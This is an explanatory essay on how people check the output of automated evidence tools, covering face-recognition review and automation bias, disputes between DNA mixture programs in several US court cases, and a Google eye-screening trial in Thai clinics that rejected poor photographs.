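People easily recognise friends in bad photographs but find strangers much harder to recognise. In the Glasgow Face Matching Test, 300 untrained people looked at pairs of sharp, well-lit portraits and judged whether each pair showed one person or two. They were right 89.9% of the time. In the Kent Face Matching Test, the two photographs came from sessions almost nine months apart on average, and pose and lighting varied. Accuracy fell to 66%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

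A face search makes the comparison harder still, because it returns the strangers who look most like the person in the probe image. *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) describes a 2015 experiment that used lists of eight candidates picked by commercial software from millions of photographs. People chose the right person 45% of the time when he was on the list, and correctly rejected the whole list 45% of the time when he wasn't. Passport officers who used such software in their daily work also made mistakes on more than half of the lists. Research cited in *Accuracy and fairness of facial recognition technology in real-world, low-quality police images* suggests that newer algorithms return wrong candidates who look more plausible, which may have made the task harder since then.

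### Poor photographs and firm answers

Merino and colleagues tested how well faces can be matched when one of the two photographs loses detail. They showed 320 pairs of mugshots to 100 untrained students and university employees. One photograph in each pair was sharp. The researchers had shrunk the other until the pupils were 30, 20, 15, 10 or 5 pixels apart, then enlarged it for display. Half the pairs showed the same man. The researchers used an algorithm to select difficult pairs, in which two different men looked alike or the same man looked different. Participants had 15 seconds to answer "no", "probably not", "unsure", "probably yes" or "yes". ArcFace, a widely used face recognition method, judged the same pairs.

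| Pixels between the pupils | People's accuracy | People's certainty index | ArcFace's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 66.2% | 79.3% | 96.9% |
| 20 | 63.5% | 78.5% | 98.4% |
| 15 | 58.3% | 78.0% | 100% |
| 10 | 50.7% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 35.9% | 70.7% | 26.6% |

The certainty index gives a full mark for a plain yes or no, half a mark for "probably" and nothing for "unsure", so the 77% does not mean that people expected to be right 77% of the time. Their answers were almost as firm at 10 pixels as at 30, even though their accuracy fell from about two in three at 30 pixels to about one in two at 10. They also answered faster when they could see less. The accuracy of 35.9% looks worse than guessing, probably in part because "unsure" answers got no credit and the pairs were misleading by design.

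From 10 pixels up, the algorithm did far better than the people who would check it. That doesn't make it safe for a search, because its threshold allowed one false match in 10,000 comparisons. At that rate, a search of a gallery the size of Florida's FACES would wrongly match about 3,850 strangers. At 5 pixels both the algorithm and the people failed, so a human reviewer is least able to help with the pictures the software is most likely to get wrong.

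### What training changes

Forensic specialists do better on good pictures. Merino and colleagues summarise an experiment in which Norell and colleagues gave 17 forensic experts and 50 students pairs of images, each with a studio portrait and a surveillance image. The experts were right on 94–99% of the sharpest pairs but only 45–54% of the poorest. Unlike the volunteers in *Peepers & Pixels*, they became much less certain as quality fell, so they seem to have known when detail was missing.

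Many people who review face searches do not have that training. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* separates facial examiners, specialists who may give expert evidence, from facial reviewers, a more varied group. In one test, passport officers did no better on average than untrained people, though individual officers ranged from 57% to 95% correct. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) cites a 2023 US Government Accountability Office report, which found that only 5% of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training in it. Across seven agencies, untrained users had run nearly 60,000 searches.

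Most of the face experiments described below used volunteers from the general public or universities. The results may be a fair guide to what an ordinary detective would do with a match, but they are a weaker guide to what a specialist unit would do. Professional examiners tend to be more cautious about declaring a match, which would protect some innocent people. Even so, their mean error rates on simulated searches have been around 30%, with wide differences between individuals.

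### When the software has already answered

A reviewer usually knows what the software found before looking at the faces. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested how much that knowledge affects people's judgment. They recruited 376 volunteers and kept the answers of the 343 who passed a check with celebrity faces. The volunteers judged on paper whether each of 12 pairs of faces showed the same person. Some saw no label, while others saw "same person" or "different people" beside each pair, and the researchers told them that the label came from a computer or from another person. Each pair was labelled "same person" for half of these volunteers and "different people" for the other half, so the labels were right half the time.

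Without a label, people mistook two different people for one 19% of the time. With "same person" beside the faces, they did so 25% of the time, and with "different people", 17%. To find out why, the researchers used signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell two kinds of thing apart from the amount of evidence that person demands:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

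H is the share of same-person pairs that people called "same", and F is the share of different-person pairs they called "same". The function z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. A higher d′ means people are better at telling same-person pairs from different-person pairs, and a higher c means they want more resemblance before they accept a match.

The labels made no clear difference to how well the volunteers could tell matching faces from non-matching ones (d′ was 1.39 without a label, 1.24 with "same" and 1.38 with "different"). But the volunteers were more willing to call two faces a match when the label read "same" (c = 0.05) than when it read "different" (c = 0.27). Apparently they were still studying the faces, and the label changed how much resemblance they needed to call a match. If that is right, telling a detective to look more carefully won't remove the bias.

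Carragher and Hancock asked whether people and software do better together. In five online experiments, volunteers judged 84 pairs of faces alone and then 84 more, with some groups seeing "Computer says: same" or "different". The real algorithm made no mistakes on the test, so the researchers added some errors. The table gives overall accuracy for four of the groups.

| What the group saw | Software alone | People alone | People with software |
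|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| Verdict and similarity score | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| Verdict from a poor system | 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.6% |
| Verdict, wrong only on easy pairs | 90.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% |

Good software helped, but every group that had it would have done better by always agreeing with it. The volunteers overruled many correct verdicts and accepted wrong ones, although the researchers had told these groups exactly how accurate the software was. The last row is the most worrying for anyone who relies on human review. In that test, the software was wrong only about pairs that at least 89% of people had judged correctly without help, yet its wrong answers still lowered accuracy on those pairs.

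The poor system did no measurable harm, even in a repeat of the experiment with people who did not know how poor it was, so they evidently noticed something was wrong. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024), a follow-up with 160 people and a 95% accurate system, found that a few people reached 100% accuracy with the software's help. An agency might therefore check matches more accurately by testing its staff and choosing the best. People who trusted automation more also gained more from it, but only because the software was nearly always right.

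The photographs in these tests were fairly good, and half the pairs really did match, so the results don't show that police should rely on the software alone. A candidate list from a search contains at most one culprit and possibly none, so someone who accepts whatever the software suggests will often accuse the wrong person.

### A score or only a verdict

Software can also show how similar two faces are and leave the user to judge. In *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) compared this approach with showing only a verdict. They used 160 pairs of faces, only 10% of which showed different people, to imitate an identity check. Volunteers judged each pair first without help and then with it. One group of 54 saw a similarity score from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the threshold. Another group of 56 saw only "match" or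 "mismatch".

The groups were about equally good at telling matches from mismatches. People who saw a score changed their confidence less when the software was close to its threshold. Those who saw a verdict changed their confidence as much on borderline pairs as on clear ones, and they were more inclined to answer "match". A third group, without software, favoured "match" about as much as the verdict group. So the score may have reduced a bias that people would otherwise have developed from seeing so many matches.

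*Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, by Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), reports less encouraging results for similarity scores. In their third experiment, 75 people saw a verdict alone for some pairs of faces and a verdict with a similarity percentage for others. The percentage raised accuracy by about one point and made people more certain. It did not help them reject wrong verdicts, although the percentages for those verdicts were mostly near the cut-off and could have served as a warning.

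Kokje and colleagues suggest that people tend to weigh the evidence when they see a score alone, while a score shown next to a verdict mainly makes the verdict more convincing. This explanation is tentative because it rests on a comparison between two different experiments. If it is correct, the phrase "a 93% match" in the file on Robert Dillon was an unfortunate way to present the result, because it combined a score with a verdict.

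### Scores, list order and criminal records

All those experiments used single pairs of faces. Stewart and Kukucka, at Towson University, simulated a search. They showed 149 people a surveillance picture of a real suspect and three candidates supposedly found by a face recognition program. The candidates were similar-looking people from the internet, all presumably innocent, so the right answer was always "none of them". The faces appeared in random order beside scores of 98, 90 and 84.

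The scores changed how similar people thought the faces were. On a scale of 1 to 7, the average similarity rating was 4.21 for the candidate with a score of 98, 3.58 for the one with 90 and 3.20 for the one with 84. But the scores did not change whom people accused. Of the 110 people who picked someone, 34.5% chose the candidate with 98, 31.8% the one with 90 and 33.6% the one with 84.

That result does not show that the scores are harmless, because with only 110 choices the study could easily have missed an effect of several percentage points. The effect on the ratings is uncertain too, since the top score always went to the first face on the page and people may rate the first face higher whatever its score. A more basic problem is that 74% of participants accused an innocent man, regardless of his score.

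In a second task, the program's screen showed a few words about each candidate's past, again assigned at random, and this time the choices shifted. Of the 84 people who picked someone, 51.2% chose the man with convictions for similar crimes, 26.2% chose the man who, according to the screen, had been in prison when the crime took place, and 22.6% chose the man who had served in the Coast Guard. Stewart and Kukucka suspect that inattentive readers noticed the word for prison but missed the dates. Attention was a problem, because only 14% of participants made fewer than two errors on a six-item check at the end.

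The two tasks don't prove that a criminal record misleads people more than a score does, because they used faces of different races. The faces were all white in the score task and all Black in the biography task, while most participants were white. People find faces of another race harder to compare, which may have left more room for bias in the biography task.

Fingerprint examiners work with similar lists, and the order did affect their decisions. Stewart and Kukucka recount that Dror and colleagues (2012) ran real database searches and shuffled the results before giving them to professional examiners. The examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one. In an earlier study, Dror and Charlton (2006) gave examiners prints they had judged before, along with a story that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. The examiners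 changed 17% of their earlier judgments, and the stories had more effect on difficult prints. These were trained people making their usual kind of decision, so the even split in the Towson experiment is weak evidence that police reviewers ignore rank and score.

### Hiding scores and shuffling the list

The simplest remedy is to remove the cues. Stewart and Kukucka recommend hiding scores and biographical details and putting the candidates in random order, as some fingerprint specialists have proposed for their field. Stewart and Kukucka did not compare screens with and without these cues, so we don't know how many false matches this would prevent.

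Hiding scores also has a drawback, because good software ranks faces better than most people do. If the culprit is usually near the top, shuffling 243 candidates makes the reviewer search the whole list for him, and experiments have found that both novices and professionals make more errors on longer lists. An agency could keep most of the benefit of the ranking by cutting the list to the top ten or so and shuffling only those.

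A better compromise is to hide the scores until the reviewer has recorded a decision. The software then reveals them, and the reviewer may change the decision but has to document the change. The reviewer can compare faces without the scores, but the detective needs them, along with the other candidates, to decide how far to trust the lead.

Stewart and Kukucka also propose adding faces of people who could not have committed the crime, such as lookalikes who had already died. A reviewer who picks one has certainly made a mistake. At present, a wrong choice looks like a right one until someone checks an alibi, so an agency can't easily learn how often its reviewers err. Of these ideas, this one would give police the most information for the least money, though each extra face makes the list longer.

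### A minimum resolution

A committee of the Organization of Scientific Area Committees for Forensic Science, which develops US forensic standards, advises that face recognition typically works better with 64 to 128 pixels between the eyes, and warns that 64 may be enough only in ideal conditions. Every reduced picture in *Peepers & Pixels* was below that range. A fixed minimum would be stricter than letting users decide whether an image is good enough. The analyst in the Robert Williams case noted that the probe image was poor but still reported several features that it shared with Williams's photograph.

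The guidance is about software, however, and Merino and colleagues did not test people at 64 pixels. Better resolution may not make the human check reliable when the candidates are close lookalikes, since people scored only 66% on the Kent test with good photographs.

Pixel counts can also mislead. Enlarging a small face adds pixels but no detail, and a phone photograph of a computer screen, like those in Dillon's case, may have many pixels and still be blurry. A useful limit would apply to the original recording and include a check for focus, light and the angle of the head.

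### A second reader

Another common proposal is to have a second person confirm the match. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires this for systems that identify people at a distance by comparing them with a database. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The requirement was originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

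The value of a second check depends on what "separately" means in practice. The Act's preamble allows one of the two people to be the system's operator and suggests that recording both checks in the system's logs could be enough. It does not say that the second reader must be unaware of the first reader's verdict, and a reader who sees "confirmed" on the form is not independent. Howard and colleagues found that a label from another person shifted false matches by 8.3 percentage points, almost the same as the 8.7 points for a computer's label, even though more volunteers said they distrusted other people's judgment than the computer's.

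Suppose each reader wrongly accepts 20% of lookalikes. If their mistakes were unrelated, two readers would both accept only 4%. But some lookalikes fool almost everyone. Even if half of them fool nobody and the other half fool only 40% of readers, each reader still accepts 20%, but both accept 8%. Hiding the first reader's verdict from the second would not lower this to 4%, because both see the same misleading resemblance.

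Experiments by Mueller and colleagues suggest that this overlap is large. Different groups of volunteers agreed closely on which pairs looked alike, with correlations of about 0.9. People's judgments correlated less with the algorithm's, at about 0.5 for matching pairs. The correlation was lower still for the 16 mismatched pairs, but that estimate is very uncertain. Two individuals would agree less closely than these group averages do, but a person's mistakes probably still differ more from an algorithm's than from another person's. Combining the person's and the algorithm's judgments can be more accurate than using either alone if the person decides without seeing the algorithm's answer. In a search, though, the algorithm has already chosen the candidate, so its score can't be counted as a new, independent judgment.

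It also matters who checks the match. *Individual differences in fusing the face identification decisions of humans and machines*, which modelled pairings of forensic examiners, students and others, found that combining two people's decisions can make accuracy better or worse, depending on who they are. Two trained examiners who work blind are a much stronger safeguard than a detective and a colleague at the next desk. The Act requires competence and training, which points towards using the examiners, but it also allows EU or national law to waive the two-person check for policing, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider the check disproportionate.

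## One DNA mixture, two programs, two answers

Another way to check a program's answer is to run the same evidence through a second program. In a federal drug case in California, experts used STRmix and TrueAllele, the two most widely used programs of their kind in the United States, to assess whether traces of DNA on the outside of a plastic bag of drugs included any from the defendant. STRmix gave a likelihood ratio of 24, meaning that the data were 24 times more probable if he had left no DNA there than if he had. TrueAllele's ratio favoured the same conclusion but was between 1.2 million and 16.7 million, depending on the reference population, as Thompson reported in *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA* (2023).

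Both results favour the defendant, but the size of the ratio matters. Suppose the other evidence had put the odds at 10 to 1 that his DNA was on the bag. A ratio of 24 changes them to 10 to 24, which leaves a 29% chance that he contributed. A ratio of 1.2 million leaves a chance of about 1 in 120,000. A juror who heard only the ratio of 24 could reasonably still suspect him.

### From faint peaks to a ratio

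Forensic laboratories examine about twenty places in human DNA, called loci, where a short sequence repeats. The number of repeats varies between people, and each version is called an allele. Everyone inherits one allele from each parent at each locus, and the two may be the same. A laboratory copies the DNA many times and sorts the fragments by length, which produces a chart with a peak for each allele. Peak height, measured in relative fluorescence units (rfu), roughly reflects the amount of DNA. Two people can produce up to four allele peaks at a locus, or fewer if any of their alleles match.

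When a sample holds only a few cells, an allele may leave no visible peak, which analysts call drop-out. A stray DNA fragment can add a peak (drop-in), and the copying process creates small false peaks. Laboratories therefore set a minimum peak height, called the analytical threshold, and ignore anything shorter. Lowering the threshold lets in more real alleles but also more false peaks.

Probabilistic genotyping software tries out possible explanations for the remaining peaks. Each explanation is a set of genotypes, meaning a pair of alleles at the locus for every contributor. The likelihood ratio for one locus is

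$$\text{LR} = \frac{\sum_j P(O \mid S_j)\,P(S_j \mid H_1)}{\sum_j P(O \mid S_j)\,P(S_j \mid H_2)}$$

O is the observed peaks, and S_j is one possible set of genotypes. H₁ is the hypothesis that the suspect contributed, and H₂ is the hypothesis that a stranger did. The first term in each sum comes from a model of peak heights, drop-out and drop-in. The second depends on how common the alleles are in the population. Mixtures allow so many genotype combinations that STRmix explores them by random sampling, according to the review *DNA Mixture Deconvolution*.

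A simplified example with invented numbers shows how much the result depends on the model. A sample from one person has a single peak at one locus, for allele 14. The suspect has alleles 14 and 17, so if the DNA is his, the 17 dropped out. Suppose such a drop-out happens 10% of the time, and that someone with two copies of 14 would produce the same chart 90% of the time. If 14 makes up a tenth of the population's alleles, about 1% of strangers have two copies and 18% have one. The chart has a probability of 0.10 if the suspect left the DNA and 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1 = 0.027 if a stranger did, so it is 3.7 times as probable if the suspect left it. But if drop-out happens only 0.1% of the time, the ratio falls to 0.11, which means the same chart is about nine times as probable if a stranger left the DNA.

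The software multiplies the ratios for all the loci, so small differences compound. If two programs differ by a factor of 1.67 at each of 21 loci, their final answers will differ by a factor of nearly 50,000, roughly the smallest gap in the California case.

### Why the programs disagreed

Thompson, who had advised the prosecution, compared the two analyses locus by locus. He attributed the conflicting results to differences in the programs' models, their cut-offs and their estimates of how much DNA each person had contributed. He also criticised TrueAllele for using an ad hoc procedure to set the likelihood ratio at some loci. The programs' developers replied that the results differed mainly because the two programs had received different data.

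Mark Perlin founded Cybergenetics, which sells TrueAllele. In their *Commentary on* Thompson's article, Perlin, Butt and Wilson (2024) point out that the laboratory's cut-off of 40 rfu left STRmix with 24 peaks at 14 loci. TrueAllele has no such cut-off and used 210 peaks at 21 loci. John Buckleton, one of STRmix's developers, co-wrote the other reply, *Comments arising from "Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA"* (Kalafut, Curran and colleagues, 2023). Both groups reran STRmix with other settings. The table's last column again assumes starting odds of 10 to 1 that the defendant contributed.

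| Analysis | Who ran or reported it | Ratio in favour of his not contributing | Chance that he contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRmix, 90 rfu, 11 peaks | Perlin and colleagues | 3.35 | 75% |
| STRmix, 40 rfu, 24 peaks | Original analysis | 24 | 29% |
| STRmix, 25 rfu | Kalafut and colleagues | 125,000 | 1 in 12,500 |
| STRmix, 20 rfu, 38 peaks | Perlin and colleagues | 30.5 million | 1 in 3 million |
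| STRmix, 10 rfu, 54 peaks | Perlin and colleagues | 4.8 million | 1 in 480,000 |
| STRmix, 10 rfu, three contributors assumed | Kalafut and colleagues | 4 | 71% |
| TrueAllele, 210 peaks | Original analysis | 1.2 to 16.7 million | 1 in 120,000 to 1 in 1.7 million |

The reruns support the developers' explanation. With a cut-off of 10 rfu, STRmix came within a factor of four of TrueAllele's lowest figure. But the peak counts exaggerate the difference in useful data. Two people have at most 84 alleles across 21 loci, so if two people left the DNA, at least 126 of TrueAllele's 210 peaks were noise or by-products of copying. TrueAllele models such peaks instead of discarding them, which may help it estimate how reliable a faint peak is. More data did not always strengthen the result, since lowering the cut-off from 20 to 10 rfu added 16 peaks and weakened it.

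According to Kalafut and colleagues, Thompson suggested rerunning STRmix with a lower cut-off because he saw faint peaks that lined up with the defendant's alleles. They counted eleven alleles between 25 and 40 rfu, of which four matched the defendant and seven did not. The prosecution had wanted the rerun, but it strengthened the defence's case.

The assumed number of contributors mattered as much as the cut-off. Adding a third person gives the software another possible source for peaks that do not fit the defendant, so the ratio falls to 4. Kalafut and colleagues saw no sign of a third person, even at 10 rfu, and ran the three-person analysis only to show the effect.

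Even the figure of 24 depends on a reporting choice. STRmix gives users a lower bound for the likelihood ratio, which protects a defendant when the ratio is above 1. Thompson pointed out that when the ratio is below 1, the lower bound exaggerates the evidence in the defendant's favour. Kalafut and colleagues also mention a ratio of 0.11 for the case, or about 9 to 1 in his favour, which may be the program's central estimate. With starting odds of 10 to 1 that he contributed, that ratio would leave a 52% chance that he did.

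Thompson recommends that analysts repeat such analyses at several cut-offs to see whether the findings change. Kalafut and colleagues object that a laboratory sets its cut-off when it tests its instruments, and that nobody can tell in a real case which of the new ratios is best. They also fear that each side would pick the number it liked. They are right that reruns cannot identify the correct ratio, but someone who sees only "24" cannot know that a different cut-off would turn it into several million. A laboratory could prevent selective reporting by specifying the extra runs in its written procedure and reporting all of them.

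No court settled the dispute. The prosecution asked the judge to exclude the STRmix result, and Kalafut and colleagues know of no earlier case in which prosecutors tried to exclude evidence from this kind of software. The judge held a hearing but did not rule. The prosecutor then dropped the more serious possession charge because of the DNA evidence, according to Perlin and colleagues, and the court accepted a plea agreement in March 2023. Thompson's *Response to False Statements Posted on SSRN by Mark Perlin* (2023) mentions a public trial, but both replies state that there was none. It is unclear whether the prosecutor would have acted differently with only one of the two ratios.

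### Testing ratios on samples of known origin

The disagreement between the two programs does not show which one to trust. Kalafut and colleagues compare the situation to two weather forecasters who make different predictions. People learn which forecaster to believe only by checking their track records.

Laboratory-made samples provide such a record, because the scientists know whose DNA they put in. Greenspoon, Schiermeier-Wood and Jenkins (2024), in *A tale of two PG systems*, ran both programs on 48 mock samples, each containing DNA from two to four people, and made 152 comparisons. In about 91% of them, the programs gave the same kind of result: that the person had contributed, that the person had not, or that the data were inconclusive. Of the 14 disagreements, two were contradictions, and in the other 12 one program's result was inconclusive. The ratios agreed less closely for people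 who had contributed under 100 picograms (trillionths of a gram) of DNA, the amount in fewer than 20 cells. When the researchers reanalysed half of the 14 mixtures in STRmix with a cut-off of 10 rfu, its ratios for these small contributors moved closer to TrueAllele's, as in the California case.

Riman, Iyer and Vallone (2021), in *Examining performance and likelihood ratios for two likelihood ratio systems*, suggest using a second program as an extra check on faint samples. A laboratory could report "inconclusive" whenever the two programs give different conclusions. In Greenspoon's test, this rule would have withheld few answers, because one program's result was already inconclusive in 12 of the 14 disagreements. The rule would have made no difference in the California case, where both programs gave the same conclusion and differed only on its strength.

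To find out whether the strength is right, scientists test calibration. For likelihood ratios, this means that a ratio of 100 turns up 100 times as often among people who contributed as among people who did not. In general:

$$\frac{P(\text{LR}=x \mid H_1)}{P(\text{LR}=x \mid H_2)} = x$$

At most one non-contributor in x should therefore get a ratio of x or higher. If scientists compare their mixtures with 100,000 people who did not contribute, no more than about 100 should score 1,000 or above. If 900 do, the program overstates the evidence. The same limit applies in the other direction, so at most one true contributor in 24 should get a ratio of 24 or more in favour of not having contributed.

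A calibrated program can give a much weaker answer than another calibrated program if it has less data, just as a forecaster without satellite pictures may give a less certain forecast than one who has them. The figures of 24 and 1.2 million could therefore both be sound.

The larger figure, however, is much harder to check than the figure of 24 because it requires far more samples. Scientists can compare a mixture with any number of non-contributors by using stored or simulated profiles, but each true contributor has to be in a mixture that somebody has made. *DNA Mixture Deconvolution* describes a study that pooled 2,825 mixtures from 31 laboratories, which is far too few to show that true contributors get a result like TrueAllele's less than once in 1.2 million times. Perlin and colleagues give a false negative rate of 1 in 222 million for the California result, but they calculated it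 from the distribution of possible ratios, and nobody has tested hundreds of millions of real mixtures.

The test samples also have to resemble the evidence. A program may be well calibrated over a whole collection of mixtures and still overstate its results for people who left only a few cells. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology addressed this problem in a 2017 addendum to its report on forensic science. As Thompson recounts, the council told judges to check whether published tests cover samples with the same amount and quality of DNA, number of contributors and share from the person of interest as the evidence.

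### Declining to answer outside the tested range

That advice amounts to a rule of abstention. A method's validated range is the set of conditions under which a laboratory's validation tests have shown that it works. A laboratory following the rule reports no ratio for a sample outside that range, however impressive the ratio might be. The rule discards evidence that may help either side. Perlin and colleagues object to declining difficult samples, arguing that defendants and victims are entitled to whatever the DNA can show. In the California case, the DNA evidence helped the defendant.

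Courts have had to decide what happens when a laboratory or a prosecutor does not abstain. In 2014 a New York grand jury indicted Oral Nicholas Hillary for strangling a twelve-year-old boy. The State Police laboratory could neither include nor exclude Hillary as a source of DNA from under the boy's fingernails, and a TrueAllele analysis was inconclusive. The prosecution then sent the data to Buckleton's institute in New Zealand for analysis with STRmix. STRmix's account of the case, *the People of the State of New York versus Oral Nicholas Hillary*, says the sample held about 100 times as much of the victim's DNA as of the other person's. STRmix gave a likelihood ratio of about 300,000 in favour of Hillary being a contributor.

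In *People v. Hillary*, the county judge, Catena (2016), excluded that result because the State Police laboratory had never tested STRmix on its own samples. Without those tests, Buckleton had borrowed some settings from other sources and set the rate of drop-in to zero, although a higher rate would have helped Hillary. Catena accepted that scientists generally consider the program reliable, and he held that a jury could weigh doubts about such extreme mixtures. The prosecution argued that the New Zealand institute had done its own validation, but Catena answered that those tests covered only data produced there. In September he refused to reconsider, because nobody disputed that the New York laboratory had not done its own tests.

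Catena did not rule on whether the sample was too small or too unequal for STRmix. Cybergenetics' *How to use threshold-based DNA software on low-level mixture evidence* (2024) reports that with lower cut-offs, the STRmix result favoured Hillary. The company sells the competing program, so its claim needs independent checking. If the claim is right, the choice of cut-off determined whether the evidence pointed towards or away from him, which is far more serious than the difference in the strength of the evidence in the California case.

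In Michigan, police found a pistol in a chest belonging to Daniel Gissantaner's roommate. The laboratory concluded that three people had left DNA on it and that the person who left the least accounted for 7% of the DNA, or about 49 picograms from eight or nine cells. STRmix gave a ratio of 49 million in favour of that person being Gissantaner. The trial judge excluded the evidence, mainly because she thought the laboratory had not validated STRmix for such small amounts and proportions of DNA.

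The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed her decision. In *United States v. Gissantaner*, Sutton (2021) wrote that the laboratory had in fact tested smaller samples, including a mixture it had made in which one person contributed 3.2% of the DNA, or 32 picograms. The FBI had also tested smaller samples. The laboratory had not supplied the ratios or the rates of false matches from its tests on similar mixtures, but Sutton left that gap to be addressed in cross-examination. He noted that the government had offered more data and the trial judge had declined it.

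The two rulings are partly consistent, since Michigan had tested its samples and New York had not, and the courts applied different legal rules. But Sutton's approach makes the validated range a weak limit. A list of tested mixtures shows that a laboratory ran the program under those conditions, but only the results can show that it worked.

Sutton was also puzzled that anyone would trust STRmix to measure a 7% share and then distrust its results for a 7% contributor. A plausible answer is that the software can estimate a person's share from all the loci together, whereas identifying that person depends on exactly which faint alleles are present.

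He was more careful about what the ratio means. The ratio concerns only whose DNA is on the gun, and a handshake with the roommate could have transferred eight or nine cells. Calibration can't remove that problem, which also applied in California, where Kalafut and colleagues had doubts about how people had stored and handled the bag.

### Guidance since 2024

In September 2024 another federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, was stricter. In *United States v. Jazzmon Russell*, it found that the record did not show that STRmix had worked reliably on the sample at issue. The trial judge had not held a hearing on the question. The court relied partly on a 2021 draft NIST report, which warned that too little public data existed for outsiders to assess these programs.

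NIST published the final version, *DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Butler, Iyer and colleagues, 2024), three months later. It reviews 20 published comparisons of such programs and includes a section on testing performance with samples similar to those in the case. It still notes the shortage of public data but omits a concern from the draft about the lack of accepted criteria for complex mixtures with little DNA.

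That account of the changes comes from Bove (2026) in *United States v. Anderson*, a Third Circuit decision that allowed TrueAllele evidence. The Pennsylvania State Police laboratory could not determine whether DNA on a gun matched Hunter Anderson's. Police sent the laboratory's data to Cybergenetics, which reported a ratio of 11.5 trillion in favour of a match. Five other programs gave similar ratios, though Cybergenetics ran those too. Anderson objected that nobody had shown that the state laboratory was set up for TrueAllele. Bove replied that the laboratory had only produced the data and not used the software. Catena had rejected much the same arrangement in *Hillary*, where New York's rules required approval of the laboratory's methods.

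If Bove's view prevails, police will still be able to get a ratio elsewhere when a laboratory abstains. That may be reasonable when the second program extracts more from the data, but it makes that program's tested limits more important. Trial courts in New York and New Jersey also rejected challenges to STRmix in 2025. In the New York case, the judge, Karen Gopee, refused a hearing on whether scientists accept the program for a mixture that may contain DNA from five or more people.

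Both Sutton and Bove relied on cross-examination to expose any remaining weakness. But Anderson had pleaded guilty after the trial judge admitted the evidence, and the California defendant also took a plea, so no jury in either case heard an expert explain how far the ratio could be trusted.

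## Eye screening in Thailand with a system that refuses poor photographs

Google tested a program in Thai clinics that checks photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's blood vessels that is caused by diabetes and can lead to blindness. The program also screens out poor photographs, whereas a forensic laboratory has to decide for itself whether a DNA sample is too poor for its software. If a photograph fell below a set standard, the program marked it ungradable and gave no diagnosis. This kept it from grading the worst pictures, but nurses and patients had to deal with the refusals.

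Thailand had good reasons to try the program. It had about 200 retina specialists for some 4.5 million patients, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020), and the health ministry wanted to screen 60% of people with diabetes every year. Nurses photographed patients' retinas at check-ups and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, a process that could take up to ten weeks. Google's program could in principle give a result in under ten minutes.

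### What happened when the program refused

In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) studied how nurses in 11 clinics used the system. The team, mostly from Google, visited the clinics regularly over eight months, watched screenings and interviewed staff. Most nurses felt able to tell whether a retina was diseased but could not judge how badly. Some hoped the system would help them persuade doctors who dismissed their readings.

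The program rejected more than a fifth of the photographs. Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans, but the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. A retinal camera takes its picture through the pupil, which narrows in a bright room, so a clinic that can't darken a room will get worse pictures even if the nurse is careful. Beede explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020) that blur or a dark area can hide parts of the retina that the program needs to analyze.

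At first, the study's rules required every patient with an ungradable photograph to see an eye specialist. That meant going to another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not easily miss work. Nurses were frustrated when they saw no sign of disease in a refused picture and thought the trip unnecessary. Some retook the photograph or tried to edit it. Okolo (2020), in *AI in the "Real World"*, notes that the extra photographs lengthened visits in clinics that already had too many patients.

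Slow internet connections made this worse, because the program ran on remote computers. Each picture took 60 to 90 seconds to upload, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. With one picture per eye, that is two to three minutes per patient before any retakes. One nurse told the researchers that her clinic could screen only ten patients in the first two hours, although people had been waiting since six in the morning.

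Google then changed the rules so that an eye specialist reviewed each ungradable picture together with the patient's medical records, and the patient travelled only if the specialist thought it necessary. Beede writes that this reduced unnecessary journeys, missed work and anxiety, but gives no figures. The program was as strict as before, and reviewing the pictures it refused took some of the specialist time that it was supposed to save.

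It is hard to say whether the program was too strict. A nurse may be right that the visible part of a retina looks healthy, but the disease could be in the part that is too dark to see. Trained readers also disagree about which images can be graded. In *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers*, the share of images that readers called ungradable ranged from 3% to 27%. The refusal rate of Google's program was within that range, so the rate alone doesn't show that the program was too strict.

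### The trial results and the programme since then

The program's accuracy was already well documented, but on easier images. *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders* (2018), a study led by the Thai retina specialist Paisan Ruamviboonsuk, tested it on 25,326 images from the national screening programme, all of them gradable. Such a study can't show how often the program would refuse a picture in a clinic.

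Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, then tested the program on patients as they arrived. The trial ran at nine primary care sites from December 2018 to March 2020 and analysed data from 7,651 patients. The program gave its result on the spot, and regional retina specialists checked every image as a precaution. The program detected 91.4% of patients with sight-threatening disease (its sensitivity), compared with 84.8% for the specialists. It correctly cleared 95.4% of patients without such disease (its specificity), almost the same share as the specialists.

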